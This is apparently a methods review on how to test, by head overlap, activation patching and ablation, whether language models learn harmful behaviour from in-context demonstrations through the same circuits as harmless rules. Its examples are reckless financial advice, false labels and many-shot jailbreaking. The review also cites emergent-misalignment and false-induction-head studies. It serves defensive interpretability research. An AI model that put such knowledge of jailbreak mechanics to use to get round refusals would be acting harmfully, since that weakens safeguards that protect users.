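Davidson and colleagues provide the best design for such a comparison, although their tasks were harmless. They asked whether a model represents a task the same way when it learns it from demonstrations as when it reads an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". Using about 50 tasks, they selected the 20 most important attention heads for demonstrations and the 20 most important for instructions. The two sets shared seven heads in each of the two Llama 3.2 3B models and four in each of the two Llama 3.1 8B models. In the shared heads, short and long instructions produced activations more like each other than like those from demonstrations.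 The pair of instructions served as a baseline for judging how much demonstrations differed from instructions, as the gardening pair does for harm.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If two methods each pick *K* heads at random from *N*, they share an average of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

Two sets of 20 heads drawn at random from the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B would share about 0.4 heads on average. The overlap follows a hypergeometric distribution, which Opiełka and colleagues used for their significance test. The probability of sharing four or more heads by chance is about 0.04%.

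This baseline is easy to beat, however, because it treats every head as equally likely to matter. If only 100 heads in the middle layers contribute to in-context learning, two random sets of 20 from those 100 share four heads on average, which is the overlap Davidson and colleagues found in the 8B models. Random sets with the same number of heads from each layer are a fairer baseline, and the benign reference pair is fairer still.

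The overlap between two benign tasks can also vary widely depending on the measure. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) compared two harmless tasks in Qwen3-4B, inferring an operator and inferring the meaning of a made-up word. The tasks shared 10 of their top 20 heads on a measure related to resolving conflicts between demonstrations, but only 4 of 20 on a measure related to attention and sensitivity to conflicting evidence. An overlap of 4 heads between a harmful and a benign task would therefore mean little without a pair of benign tasks measured the same way for comparison.

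The ranking is also noisy. Opiełka and colleagues found that most heads had almost no causal effect, so the last few heads in a top 20 may barely differ from the ones left out. Selecting heads separately from two halves of the same data shows how much overlap is possible, and reporting several values of *K* shows whether the result depends on the cut-off. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some heads that matter for a task consistently work against the demonstrated answer, so researchers should compare heads that promote the answer separately from heads that oppose it.

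Besides counting shared heads, Davidson and colleagues borrowed a technique from brain imaging, in which researchers locate a region with one task and record its activity during another. They built some vectors from heads located with instructions and activations recorded from demonstrations, and others the opposite way round. Every mixed vector worked worse than the ordinary ones, but the first kind usually worked better than the second. When they used heads with the lowest causal scores instead, accuracy fell to the baseline or below.

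They supported this asymmetry with the average causal indirect effects of each set of heads, shown here for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Heads located with | Effect in demonstration prompts | Effect in instruction prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

The instruction heads have an effect of 0.0037 in demonstration prompts, about twice the demonstration heads' effect of 0.0019 in instruction prompts. But the heads located in each setting also differ in strength, with an average effect of 0.0147 in demonstration prompts and 0.0067 in instruction prompts. The asymmetry in the causal scores reverses when each score is divided by the effect of the setting's own heads, which gives 25% for the instruction heads and 28% for the demonstration heads. In the other three models, instruction heads reach 16% to 23% and demonstration heads 33% to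 50%. Researchers should choose between raw and relative effects before they see the results.

To apply this design to harm, the researcher locates one set of heads with reckless demonstrations and another with colour-rule demonstrations, then records both sets on both kinds of prompt. The researcher adds the resulting four vectors to prompts without demonstrations. Suppose no replies are reckless at baseline, and the vector recorded on reckless prompts makes 40% of replies reckless when taken from the reckless heads and 30% when taken from the colour-rule heads, so it keeps three quarters of its effect. If the pot-gardening vector also keeps three quarters of its effect when taken from its reference partner's heads, there is no sign that reckless learning depends on special heads. If the reckless vector instead kept only a fifth, separate learners would look more likely.

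### Why another method finds 73% overlap

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compared demonstrations with instructions, but its result looks like the opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Davidson and colleagues found that four of 20 heads were shared, while Yang, Li and colleagues found that 73% were shared, averaged over 17 tasks.

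The two groups studied largely different heads. Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, averaged over all tasks. Yang and colleagues selected them separately for each task, by decoding each head's output into words. They counted a head if at least one of its top ten words described the task, such as "city" for naming capitals, in at least 10% of prompts. They found that these "lexical task heads" were largely disjoint from the top 20 function-vector heads in the same model, so both results can be correct. The 10% threshold may also have raised the overlap, because it sets no limit on the number of heads, and larger sets share more by chance.

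Opiełka and colleagues found a similar split when they used RSA to select the heads that represented a relation consistently across formats. In each of their four models, at most four of the top 20 heads by this measure were also among the top 20 by causal effect. Heads selected by what they represent seem more likely to be shared across different prompts, while those selected by causal effect seem more likely to be tied to a particular kind of prompt.

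A study of harm should therefore use both methods and report them separately. But decoding heads into words is harder with reckless advice than with capital cities. A word list containing "risk" and "gamble" would also pick out heads that respond to any discussion of investment, so the researcher should check that the same heads don't pass the test on sound advice.

Even a high overlap between the heads used for harmful and benign tasks would not show what information those heads carry. Yang and colleagues found one head in layer 16 that produced words for cities when the task was naming capitals and words for companies when the task was naming a product's maker. Activations from a related task were also less effective at triggering the target task than the target task's own activations, even though the tasks shared some heads.

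### The evidence on harmful demonstrations

No published study appears to have compared task vectors, or the heads that produce them, between harmful and benign demonstrations. The closest measurement comes from Chen and colleagues, who recorded a gradual drift in activations as they added more harmful demonstrations. But every prompt ended with a harmful query, so the activations reflect both the query and whatever the demonstrations taught. They also ran no matching series with benign counter-default demonstrations, which might have caused a similar drift. Dai and Patel compared harmful and benign demonstrations directly, but measured only behaviour.

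Studies of fine-tuned models are closer in method. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models by subtracting the average activation of aligned responses from that of misaligned ones. It concludes that these directions are domain-specific, whereas earlier work on other datasets reported a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between such directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for shared attention heads in three versions of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned on different harmful data. Restoring the original contributions of five selected heads reduced misalignment more than restoring those of matched random heads.

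These results can't replace the missing experiment. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can create representations that demonstrations would never produce. The comparisons were also between different kinds of misalignment, so we can infer little from their similarity, whether low or high, about whether harmful learning differs from harmless learning.

### Why similar vectors need a causal test

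Even a careful measurement of similarity doesn't establish that two vectors do the same thing. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that the same representations can support different functions in a simple network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, whose output is $W_2 W_1 x$. Different representations can also support the same function. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but leaves every output the same. In one example, the network solved the task with hidden activations that formed the shape of an elephant.

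Their proof concerns networks with different weights, while a study of harmful demonstrations compares two prompts in one model. Both vectors therefore pass through the same later layers, but those layers may respond strongly to some directions and ignore others. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they have opposite effects if the later layers respond only to the second number. A gate could respond this way to a small component that distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones. The vectors (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, but they have the same effect if the later layers respond only to the first number.

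Opiełka and colleagues found that dissimilar vectors can have a common effect. Function vectors from multiple-choice and open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal, but copying the average output of a single head from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the correct answer by as much as 23 percentage points. Copying in the opposite direction raised it by at most 2 points. Measuring only cosine similarity, or testing only the second direction, would have missed nearly all of this transfer.

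## Patching activations between harmful and benign prompts

Similar task vectors can have different effects and dissimilar ones the same effect, so researchers have to exchange two representations to find out whether they serve the same function. They do this by activation patching, which copies activations from a prompt with one set of demonstrations (the donor) into a prompt with another (the recipient). If activations from harmful demonstrations work as well in a benign prompt as that prompt's own activations, the model's later layers can use either. If they work less well, harm is only one possible reason, and most of the experimental design is meant to rule out the others.

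### A rule that both prompts can teach

Reckless advice and the colour rule worked for comparing task vectors, but they are unsuitable as donor and recipient for patching. Activations from reckless advice contain nothing about colours, so copying them into a colour prompt should fail whether or not harmful learning has its own mechanism. Patching between two unrelated benign tasks would fail for the same reason.

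*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) shows that this kind of failure can be nearly complete. Eight models learned from demonstrations to match names with sports, and Kim replaced the output of a late MLP at the final token. On average, the models kept 113.8% of the benefit of the demonstrations when the replacement came from another prompt in the same task category, but only 0.9% when it came from a different category. Every task was harmless, so a result near 1% for reckless advice and colours would not be evidence about harm.

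The donor and recipient prompts should therefore teach the same abstract rule, one that is harmful in one setting and harmless in another. One such rule is to recommend the option with the less certain outcome. This gamble rule produces reckless advice about someone's emergency savings, but it is harmless when it favors an untried soufflé over the usual stew, or puts everything on one share in an investing game with pretend money. A pilot should confirm that, without demonstrations, the model rarely recommends the less certain option in any of these settings.

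Each of the other harmful behaviours needs its own rule. For false labels, the rule might be to swap two labels, which is harmless for film genres but harmful for food-safety checks. For jailbreaking, the rule might be to answer requests that the model would normally refuse. The benign version would use harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake.

### Running the patch

Suppose the recipient prompt contains eight cooking demonstrations of the gamble rule and a new cooking question. Every demonstrated answer starts by naming the chosen option, so the model names its choice immediately after the prompt's final token. The researcher intervenes at that token. The outcome *M* is again a difference in log-probability, that of an answer naming the gamble minus that of an answer naming the safe option.

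The researcher first runs the donor prompt and saves the outputs of the chosen attention heads. The recipient prompt then needs three runs. In the full run, nothing changes. In the ablated run, the researcher replaces the heads' outputs with their averages over prompts that demonstrate ordinary, cautious advice. In the patched run, the donor's outputs take their place. The restoration score is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{ablated}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{ablated}}}$$

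If the margins were 3.0 in the full run, 0.5 in the ablated run and 2.35 in the patched run, *R* would be 1.85/2.5, or 0.74, meaning that the donor's activations restored about three quarters of what the ablation removed. A score of 0 means that they restored nothing, and a negative score means that they pushed the model towards the safe option. Scores can also exceed 1. Kim suggests that a donor can carry a purer signal of the task than the recipient formed, which would explain the 113.8%.

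Dividing by a small number makes *R* erratic. If the full margin were 0.6 and the ablated margin 0.5, an error of 0.05 in the patched margin would change *R* by 0.5. Researchers can drop recipients on which the ablation has little effect, provided they drop the same ones for every donor, or they can average the margins before dividing.

In artificial tasks, the tokens in two prompts can be aligned exactly. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, built demonstrations of six tokens each and queries of four, and checked the length of every prompt before using it. Natural-language questions on different topics can't be aligned this precisely, so copying activations by position could replace the activation for a noun with the activation for a full stop.

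The simplest solution is to patch only at tokens that every prompt contains, such as the final one. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) copied activations from the colon in prompts with up to 32 demonstrations into prompts with none, so the prompts need not be the same length. A difference in length may still weaken the transfer, so harmful and benign donors should match each other in length even if neither matches the recipient. Averaging an attention head's output over many donor prompts, as in a function vector, also avoids the alignment problem and removes details of individual questions.

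To choose a patching site, Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and then narrowing down. Late in the model, a patch of the whole stream carries the donor's answer along with its rule, so it can't separate their effects by itself. The final set of heads should include those found with harmful demonstrations and those found with benign ones. These heads should be located by patching within a topic, on a separate part of the data. Choosing the site with the largest difference between harmful and benign donors would bias the experiment toward finding a difference.

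**Patching in both directions.** Restoring a behaviour tests whether the copied activations are sufficient for it. Overwriting heads in an intact gamble prompt with activations from a cautious one tests whether the original activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. Restoring one head has no effect if a rule needs two together, and overwriting one has no effect if either is enough, because the other takes over. A researcher who restored heads one at a time could conclude that a rule had failed to transfer when it needed two of them. Researchers can avoid this mistake by patching all the selected heads together before patching them individually.

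### The donor grid

The researcher keeps the recipient fixed and varies the donor's rule and whether following it is harmful. Investing is a convenient donor topic because it can involve either real savings or pretend money in a game, and both versions are about equally unrelated to cooking. A second rule, recommending the most expensive option, is also harmful with real savings and harmless in the game. In each question, the gamble and the most expensive option should be different choices. The scores below are invented.

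| Donor demonstrations | Rule | Harmful | *R* in the cooking prompt |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Cooking, different questions | Gamble | No | 0.90 |
| Investing pretend money | Gamble | No | 0.74 |
| Investing real savings | Gamble | Yes | 0.56 |
| Investing pretend money | Most expensive | No | 0.22 |
| Investing real savings | Most expensive | Yes | 0.06 |

Moving from cooking donors to real savings costs 0.34. It would be wrong to blame all of that on harm, because moving from cooking to the harmless investing game already costs 0.16. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two losses:

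$$\big[R_{\text{cooking}} - R_{\text{real savings}}\big] - \big[R_{\text{cooking}} - R_{\text{pretend money}}\big] = 0.34 - 0.16 = 0.18$$

The cooking score cancels out, leaving 0.74 − 0.56, but it is still worth measuring. If activations from other cooking prompts restored only 0.2, the chosen heads would carry too little of the rule for any comparison to be very informative.

Donors with the other rule can't supply the gamble rule, so whatever they restore must come from something more general, such as the format or the habit of naming an option. Subtracting that amount leaves 0.52 for pretend money (0.74 − 0.22) and 0.50 for real savings (0.56 − 0.06). In this example, the harmful donors carry the gamble rule almost as well as the benign ones, but they lack something that benign donors supply whichever rule they teach. A researcher who had tested only the gamble rule would have taken the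 gap of 0.18 (0.74 − 0.56) as evidence of a separate way of learning harmful rules.

Experimenters should also run the grid in the other direction, with real savings as the recipient and a second harmful topic, such as risky sports advice, as the comparison. The two directions may well give different results. For instance, a gate that responds to harmful questions could stop a benign donor from working in a harmful prompt without stopping a harmful donor from working in a benign one.

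As with the benign reference pair, one pair of topics isn't enough, especially since the model may treat the pretend-money set as partly harmful because it sounds like real investing. Board games or gardening could serve as further benign donors, and adding more rules would show whether the result is specific to gambling.

### Controls for what the donor supplies

*Artificial Unintelligence?* (Desai and Pendharkar, 2026) is the best template for the controls. It examines whether a model can use activations from one harmless task in another. The tasks involved moving around a cycle, such as naming the day two days after Wednesday or the month before June. Seven of the nine task families passed the entry tests in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of the seven, the researchers found a small set of MLP neurons in one layer that was sufficient for the task on the prompts used for selection. They then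 ran prompts from one task with another task's neurons set to zero, filled those neurons with activations from the other task, and calculated *R*.

The matched donor came from another family but performed the same step, such as moving forward by two. Desai and Pendharkar compared it with three controls. A wrong-shift donor came from the same family but moved by a different number of steps. A shuffled donor had activations from half a cycle away. The last control used a random set of equally many neurons with similar activations. They also patched the target task with its own activations, and kept a comparison only if this restored at least 0.80. They excluded examples where the ablation changed the margin by less than 0.05, which is a lenient threshold given how unstable *R* becomes near it.

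Matched donors restored 0.651 more than wrong-shift donors (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838), even though the tasks' neuron sets overlapped little (median intersection over union 0.122). Judged only by their shared components, the tasks would have seemed almost unrelated.

The matched donors' advantage was 0.651 over the wrong-shift donors but only 0.252 over the average of all three controls. If both figures cover the same interventions, the shuffled and random controls averaged about 0.05 below the matched donors. Much of the 0.651 gap must then come from how badly the wrong-shift donors did. A donor that moves by the wrong number of steps promotes a wrong answer, so comparing against it counts the damage done by a wrong rule as well as the help given by the right one. A harm study that used only different-rule donors would have the same problem, and reporting every control separately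 would fix it.

The low overlap also needs a qualification, because the donor task's neurons played some role in the target task even though the search hadn't selected them for it. The patch went into those neurons, and an example counted only if silencing them affected the target task.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow. Desai and Pendharkar sensibly reduced 161 comparisons to 42 directed pairs of tasks before resampling, but the pairs are not independent because they come from only seven families, each of which appears in twelve pairs. Resampling the families would be safer, and a harm study would similarly resample topics and rules rather than prompts. Llama 3.1 8B yielded only ten usable comparisons, so the result depends on one other model.

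The controls carry over to the gamble rule with little change. Expensive-option donors replace wrong-shift donors. For the shuffled control, the researcher can use demonstrations that recommend the gamble half the time, which have the right topic and format but no consistent rule. Random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones and have outputs of similar size. A cooking prompt patched with activations from other cooking prompts provides the ceiling.

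### Transferring the rule or the answer

A patch can succeed because the donor's activations contain the answer itself. In one of Kim's tests, the donor's demonstrations paired Tim with basketball and the recipient's paired him with tennis. Copying the residual stream at the final token made the model answer "basketball" in 62% of cases.

Wessel used prompts to teach Gemma 2 2B patterns of three arbitrary words, in which the third repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). With one demonstration of ABA, the model was right 17% of the time. Wessel then ran the model on ten demonstrations and copied the outputs of three groups of attention heads into its run on the one-demonstration prompt, which raised accuracy to 88%. Patching a prompt with no demonstrations raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Copying from the same number of randomly chosen heads did not raise accuracy in either case.

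However, the donor and recipient shared the same words, and one group of heads retrieved the output word. Patching that group alone raised one-demonstration accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that injecting the answer would have produced 99%, the model's normal accuracy with ten demonstrations. But a partial injection could also fall short of 99%, so the 88% probably reflects both the rule and the answer.

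The shuffled-token control is cleaner because the donor prompt followed the same rule as the recipient but shared no words with it, so it couldn't supply the answer. Wessel applied this control only to the heads that identify the pattern. In Gemma, patching these heads raised accuracy to 71% with matching words and 54% with different ones, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on the words. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 83% in both cases. The 54% and 83% results, rather than the 88%, are the evidence that an abstract rule can move between prompts.

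*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses a similar control for reasoning problems, taking the donor from a randomly chosen different question so that the patch can't supply the right numbers. In the gamble study, cooking donors need different questions from the recipient, or the ceiling will be too high and the loss from changing topic will look too large. If the gamble came second in both prompts, a patch that carried only "choose the second option" would also look like successful transfer. Placing the gamble first in half the donors and second in the other half, independently of its place in the recipient, makes this error detectable. A patch that carries the rule will work whether or not the positions match, while one that carries only a position will work when they match and favor the wrong option when they don't.

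### What shared heads add

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports much more overlap between two harmless tasks than there was in Desai and Pendharkar's experiment. GPT-2 Medium used 25 of the same 32 attention heads (78%) to identify who received something in a sentence and to name an object's colour. Both tasks involve choosing one of several items in the prompt and copying it. Overlap with two less similar tasks, recalling capital cities and choosing a year later than a given one, was only 17% to 25%. This is further evidence that comparing tasks is informative only if they share a rule.

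In addition to counting, the researchers intervened to improve GPT-2 Medium's performance on the colour task. The model was right only 49.6% of the time, apparently because four heads that suppress wrong candidates in the other task weren't suppressing the wrong colours. Forcing those heads to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%.

The rise in accuracy is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, and one of the four heads lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Adjusting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The changes in heads that the researchers did not adjust are more persuasive. After the intervention, the heads that copy the answer attended less to wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right one, as predicted from the circuit in the other task. A harm study could similarly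 test whether a harmful donor changes the activity of later heads in the way a benign donor does.

Even in GPT-2 XL, where the two tasks shared none of their top ten heads, several of those heads did the same kind of copying in both tasks. Larger models have more heads that can do a given job, so as models grow, low overlap becomes less informative and patching becomes more useful.

*Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025) offers a way to study the heads separately from the patched content. It keeps the content and the test task fixed and changes only the task used to select the heads. In the gamble study, the researcher could patch the same cooking activations through heads selected with real savings and through heads selected with pretend money. If the first set restored much less, the difference would lie in which heads the model uses.

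### Activations the model never produces

Patching can put a model in a state that no ordinary prompt would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the circle. Copying some heads' activations from a real-savings prompt and leaving the rest from a cooking prompt makes a similar mixture.

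The departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It is a serious problem if it activates a pathway that ordinary prompts never activate, because the patch may then produce the expected answer through that pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect this. They added pathways to four language models that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them.

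On a task about pronouns, discarding patched activations that lay far from natural ones was not a reliable way to remove successes that relied on a planted pathway. Two standard distance measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying these successes, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did.

Looking further along in the model worked better. Liu and Chen forced later neurons to stay within the ranges they occupy in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. The test's AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it often did little better than chance when only the combination of neuron activations was unusual.

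The results are fairly reassuring for ordinary patching. In the unmodified models, no successful patch that copied a whole activation lost more than a typical margin under this test. Methods that search for the most effective direction to patch did worse when planted pathways were present. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of their successes relied on the easily detectable kinds of pathway. These results favour copying activations without scaling them up or optimising them when comparing harmful and benign prompts. The reassurance is partial because Liu and Chen replaced the entire residual stream at one token, not a selection of heads, and the test would have missed nearly all of the subtler pathways.

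Unusual states can also bias the grid without activating any hidden pathway. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with the state of the others, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. If real-savings activations are further from cooking activations than pretend-money activations are, distance may account for part of the harm contrast. The researcher should report both distances and look for benign donors at least as far from the recipient as the harmful ones.

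### Scoring more than the first word

Patching studies usually score the next token, which is quick and precise but can mislead, partly because the results depend on the scale used. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject looked more important when effects were measured by probability than by a difference in scores. The margin in *R* avoids most of this distortion, but a patch that simply damages the model makes all answers more equal, which will look like restoration if the ablated model favoured the safe option. The random-head control and the separate log-probabilities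 of the two answers will show whether this has happened.

Accuracy on a single token may also differ greatly from accuracy on the whole answer. In another of Wessel's tasks, Gemma 2 2B had to complete a string of three letters after two demonstrations of a rule that changed the first letter. It got the unchanged third letter right every time, but the first letter only 23.6% of the time and the whole string only 17.6% of the time.

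When a model gives advice, the end of its reply can contradict the opening. A reply might name the single share first and then spend three sentences warning against it, so the margin would indicate a gamble even though a reader would see advice against one. The researcher should therefore also let the patched model write full replies, and have raters who don't know which donor was used judge what each reply recommends.

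In a full reply, each new token after the first word can attend directly to the recipient's demonstrations, bypassing the patched token. A weak donor could appear to work because the cooking demonstrations are still in the prompt. The researcher can patch or ablate the same heads at every token of the reply, or use a recipient with no demonstrations, so that the rule can come only from the donor. If the margin and the full replies rank the donors differently, the replies are the better measure of behaviour, because the margin reflects only the start of the reply.

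### A trial on a model with known pathways

Patching can go wrong in many ways, so researchers should first run the whole procedure on a small model whose pathways they already know. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained suitable models in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. These two-layer transformers had to infer from four demonstrations whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string. When both tasks were equally common throughout training, the models that learned them used one pathway for both. When copying the last symbol dominated early in training, the tasks came to rely mainly on different parts of the second layer.

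The researchers ran each model on demonstrations of the wrong task and replaced the activations of one part of the second layer at a time with those from a run on the right task. Attention in that layer uses keys, which help determine where a head attends, and values, which determine what it copies. The table gives the percentage of lost accuracy that each patch recovered.

| Part restored | Shared pathway: first / last symbol | Mostly separate pathways: first / last symbol |
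|---|---:|---:|
| Keys | 99.8 / 99.3 | 81.2 / 39.0 |
| Values | 0.7 / 0.5 | 19.7 / 19.3 |
| Keys and values | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Input to the MLP | 0.2 / 0.1 | 54.9 / 89.3 |

Restoring keys and values together recovered everything in both kinds of model, so patching only at that level would not have distinguished a shared pathway from separate ones. In the models with separate pathways, the second layer's attention can copy the last symbol but isn't needed for it. Removing that attention left accuracy on the last symbol at 99.1% and cut accuracy on the first to about 2%. Patching only attention heads can also mislead, since the main route for one of the tasks ran through an MLP.

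A trial of the donor grid would need a little more, because copying the first symbol and copying the last are different rules. The researcher could teach one rule with three sets of symbols, two standing in for benign topics and one for the harmful topic. Some models should use one pathway for all three sets, and others a separate pathway for the harmful stand-in. Nobody has shown that the order of training will produce this separation, so the researcher would have to confirm it by ablation. Planting a pathway that the researcher can switch off, as Liu and Chen did, gives a more certain answer and works in larger pretrained models.

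Whoever runs the patching shouldn't know which models have a shared pathway and which have separate ones. The contrast should be near zero in the models with a shared pathway and clearly positive in the others. It helps to train many models, because recovery varied widely between training runs when the pathways were separate, and only 22 of the 100 models trained on an even mixture learned both tasks well. A procedure that can't distinguish the two kinds of small model isn't ready for comparing harmful and benign learning, though one that works on two layers may still fail on thirty-two.

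## Removing attention heads and scoring both kinds of learning

In an ablation experiment, the researcher removes a set of attention heads and measures how much harmful and how much benign in-context learning remains. This shows whether the two kinds of learning depend on the same heads, which a defender needs to know before removing any. Patching instead tests whether activations from harmful demonstrations can replace activations from benign ones.

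In the finance example, the researcher ranks the heads twice on one part of the data, once by their effect on learning reckless advice and once by their effect on learning to open answers with a colour. They decide how many heads to remove, say 20 from each ranking, and then test the removals on data not used for the ranking, preferably on a new topic. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, separated the two stages well, ranking heads on 26 tasks and testing their removal on 19 others.

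On the new data, the researcher removes each set of heads in turn and scores both recklessness and the colour rule, in the same replies where possible. They repeat this with many random sets of 20 heads. Finally, they run the whole procedure on the benign reference pair (the colour rule and the preference for pots) to see how unevenly removing heads affects two harmless rules.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

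The three ways of removing a head differ in what the model loses. Zero ablation removes everything the head contributes, including any constant part that later layers rely on for every prompt. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes what varies between prompts. Counterfactual ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a matched prompt, so the model loses only what distinguishes the two prompts.

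The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a result. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* reports both for eight heads that supported the right answer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The model had to infer a rule about pairs of numbers from four demonstrations and answer A or B. Setting the heads' outputs to zero cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while replacing them with their averages raised it to 63.4%. Guessing would give about 50%, so zeroing the heads must have pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as depriving it of information.

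Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation for this reason, though their main findings also held when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with outputs from other heads. An average of a head's output over reckless demonstrations alone would still carry the reckless pattern, since function vectors are sums of such averages. Averaging over many different tasks, or over prompts with sound advice, avoids this problem.

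Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used counterfactual ablation. While a model read false sums such as 1+1=3, they replaced the outputs of selected heads with the outputs those heads produced when the sums in the same prompt were true. This is the most specific of the three methods, and it substitutes only outputs that the heads really produce. But true sums are also evidence for ordinary addition, so the substitution may both remove the false pattern and push the model back towards its default. In the finance example, outputs from sound demonstrations could similarly make the model more cautious than it would be with no demonstrations.

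Mean ablation over varied prompts is therefore a sensible main method, with counterfactual ablation as a check. Zero ablation is still useful for comparison with older studies, but if harmful and benign learning differ only under zero ablation, damage to the model is the more likely explanation.

### Measuring the gain from demonstrations

A model's score after demonstrations combines what it learned from them with what it would have done anyway. To isolate the learning, the researcher subtracts the score without demonstrations, and does so separately for the intact and the ablated model:

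$$G = S_k - S_0, \qquad G_{\text{abl}} = S_k^{\text{abl}} - S_0^{\text{abl}}$$

Here $S_k$ is the share of replies that follow the demonstrated pattern after *k* demonstrations, and $S_0$ is the share without any. The ratio $G_{\text{abl}}/G$ is the fraction of the learning that remains after the heads are removed. Removing heads can change how the model behaves without demonstrations, so reusing $S_0$ from the intact model saves a run but can make this ratio wrong. The following invented results illustrate the problem.

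| Pattern and model | No demonstrations | Sixteen demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reckless advice, intact | 5% | 55% | 50 points |
| Reckless advice, heads removed | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Colour rule, intact | 1% | 51% | 50 points |
| Colour rule, heads removed | 1% | 31% | 30 points |

With the baselines remeasured after the ablation, both gains fall from 50 points to 30. A researcher who reused the old baselines would calculate a reckless gain of 55 − 5, or 50 points, and a colour gain of 31 − 1, or 30 points. They would wrongly conclude that harmful learning had survived completely and that the heads served only benign learning. The ablation made the model more reckless in general, which hid the fact that it was learning less from the reckless demonstrations.

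This correction is especially important in studies of jailbreaking because some components contribute to refusal whether or not the prompt contains demonstrations. Removing them makes the model comply more often even without demonstrations. Compliance after demonstrations can then stay high or rise, even though the demonstrations have less effect.

Even after remeasuring, the answer can depend on the scale. The losses in the table are equal in percentage points, but in log-odds the reckless gain falls from 3.1 to 1.3, so 41% of it survives, compared with 82% of the colour gain. The learning law from Bigelow and colleagues describes demonstrations as adding to the log-odds, which is a reason to prefer that scale, but percentage points are closer to what users experience. Researchers should choose a main scale in advance and treat a difference that appears on only one scale as unresolved. Results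 differ less between the scales when the ablation leaves the baseline unchanged, which is another reason to avoid zero ablation.

Gains are also noisier than single scores. If each cell of the table came from 400 independent test questions, the 95% margin would be about 7 or 8 points on each 20-point loss and about 11 points on the difference between the two losses.

### Halawi and colleagues' five heads

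The best-known ablation result on harmful demonstrations is the one from Halawi and colleagues, who removed five heads from GPT-J in 2023. They chose the heads on a toy task, sorting words such as "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals, with every demonstration mislabelled. Each head received a score for how strongly it attended to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new item:

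$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} a^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} a^h(x, y_i)$$

In this formula, $a^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention that head *h* pays to the label of demonstration *i* while the model processes the new item *x*. The true class of the new item is *c*, the true class of demonstration *i* is $c_i$, and *m* is the number of possible labels. If the new item is "beet", a head scores highly by attending to the labels after "tomato" and "garlic", and not to the one after "hockey".

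Setting the five highest-scoring heads to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations across 14 real datasets, which covered sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference and topic classification. It lowered accuracy with correct demonstrations by only 1.3 percentage points. Removing five random heads barely helped. In the toy task, the five highest-scoring heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the true label's, consistent with their name, "false induction heads". The average difference was −0.04 for 100 random sets of five heads.

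The design had several strengths. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using one task and found that removing them also worked on others, included a random control, and checked the heads' outputs as well as their attention. They also acknowledged the risks of setting outputs to zero and suggested using averages instead in future work. But they removed the five heads from only one model, so the evidence is narrow even though it covers 14 datasets. When they removed all the late attention heads instead, accuracy with false labels rose by about 10 points in GPT-J and 4 in GPT-2 XL, but fell slightly in GPT-NeoX.

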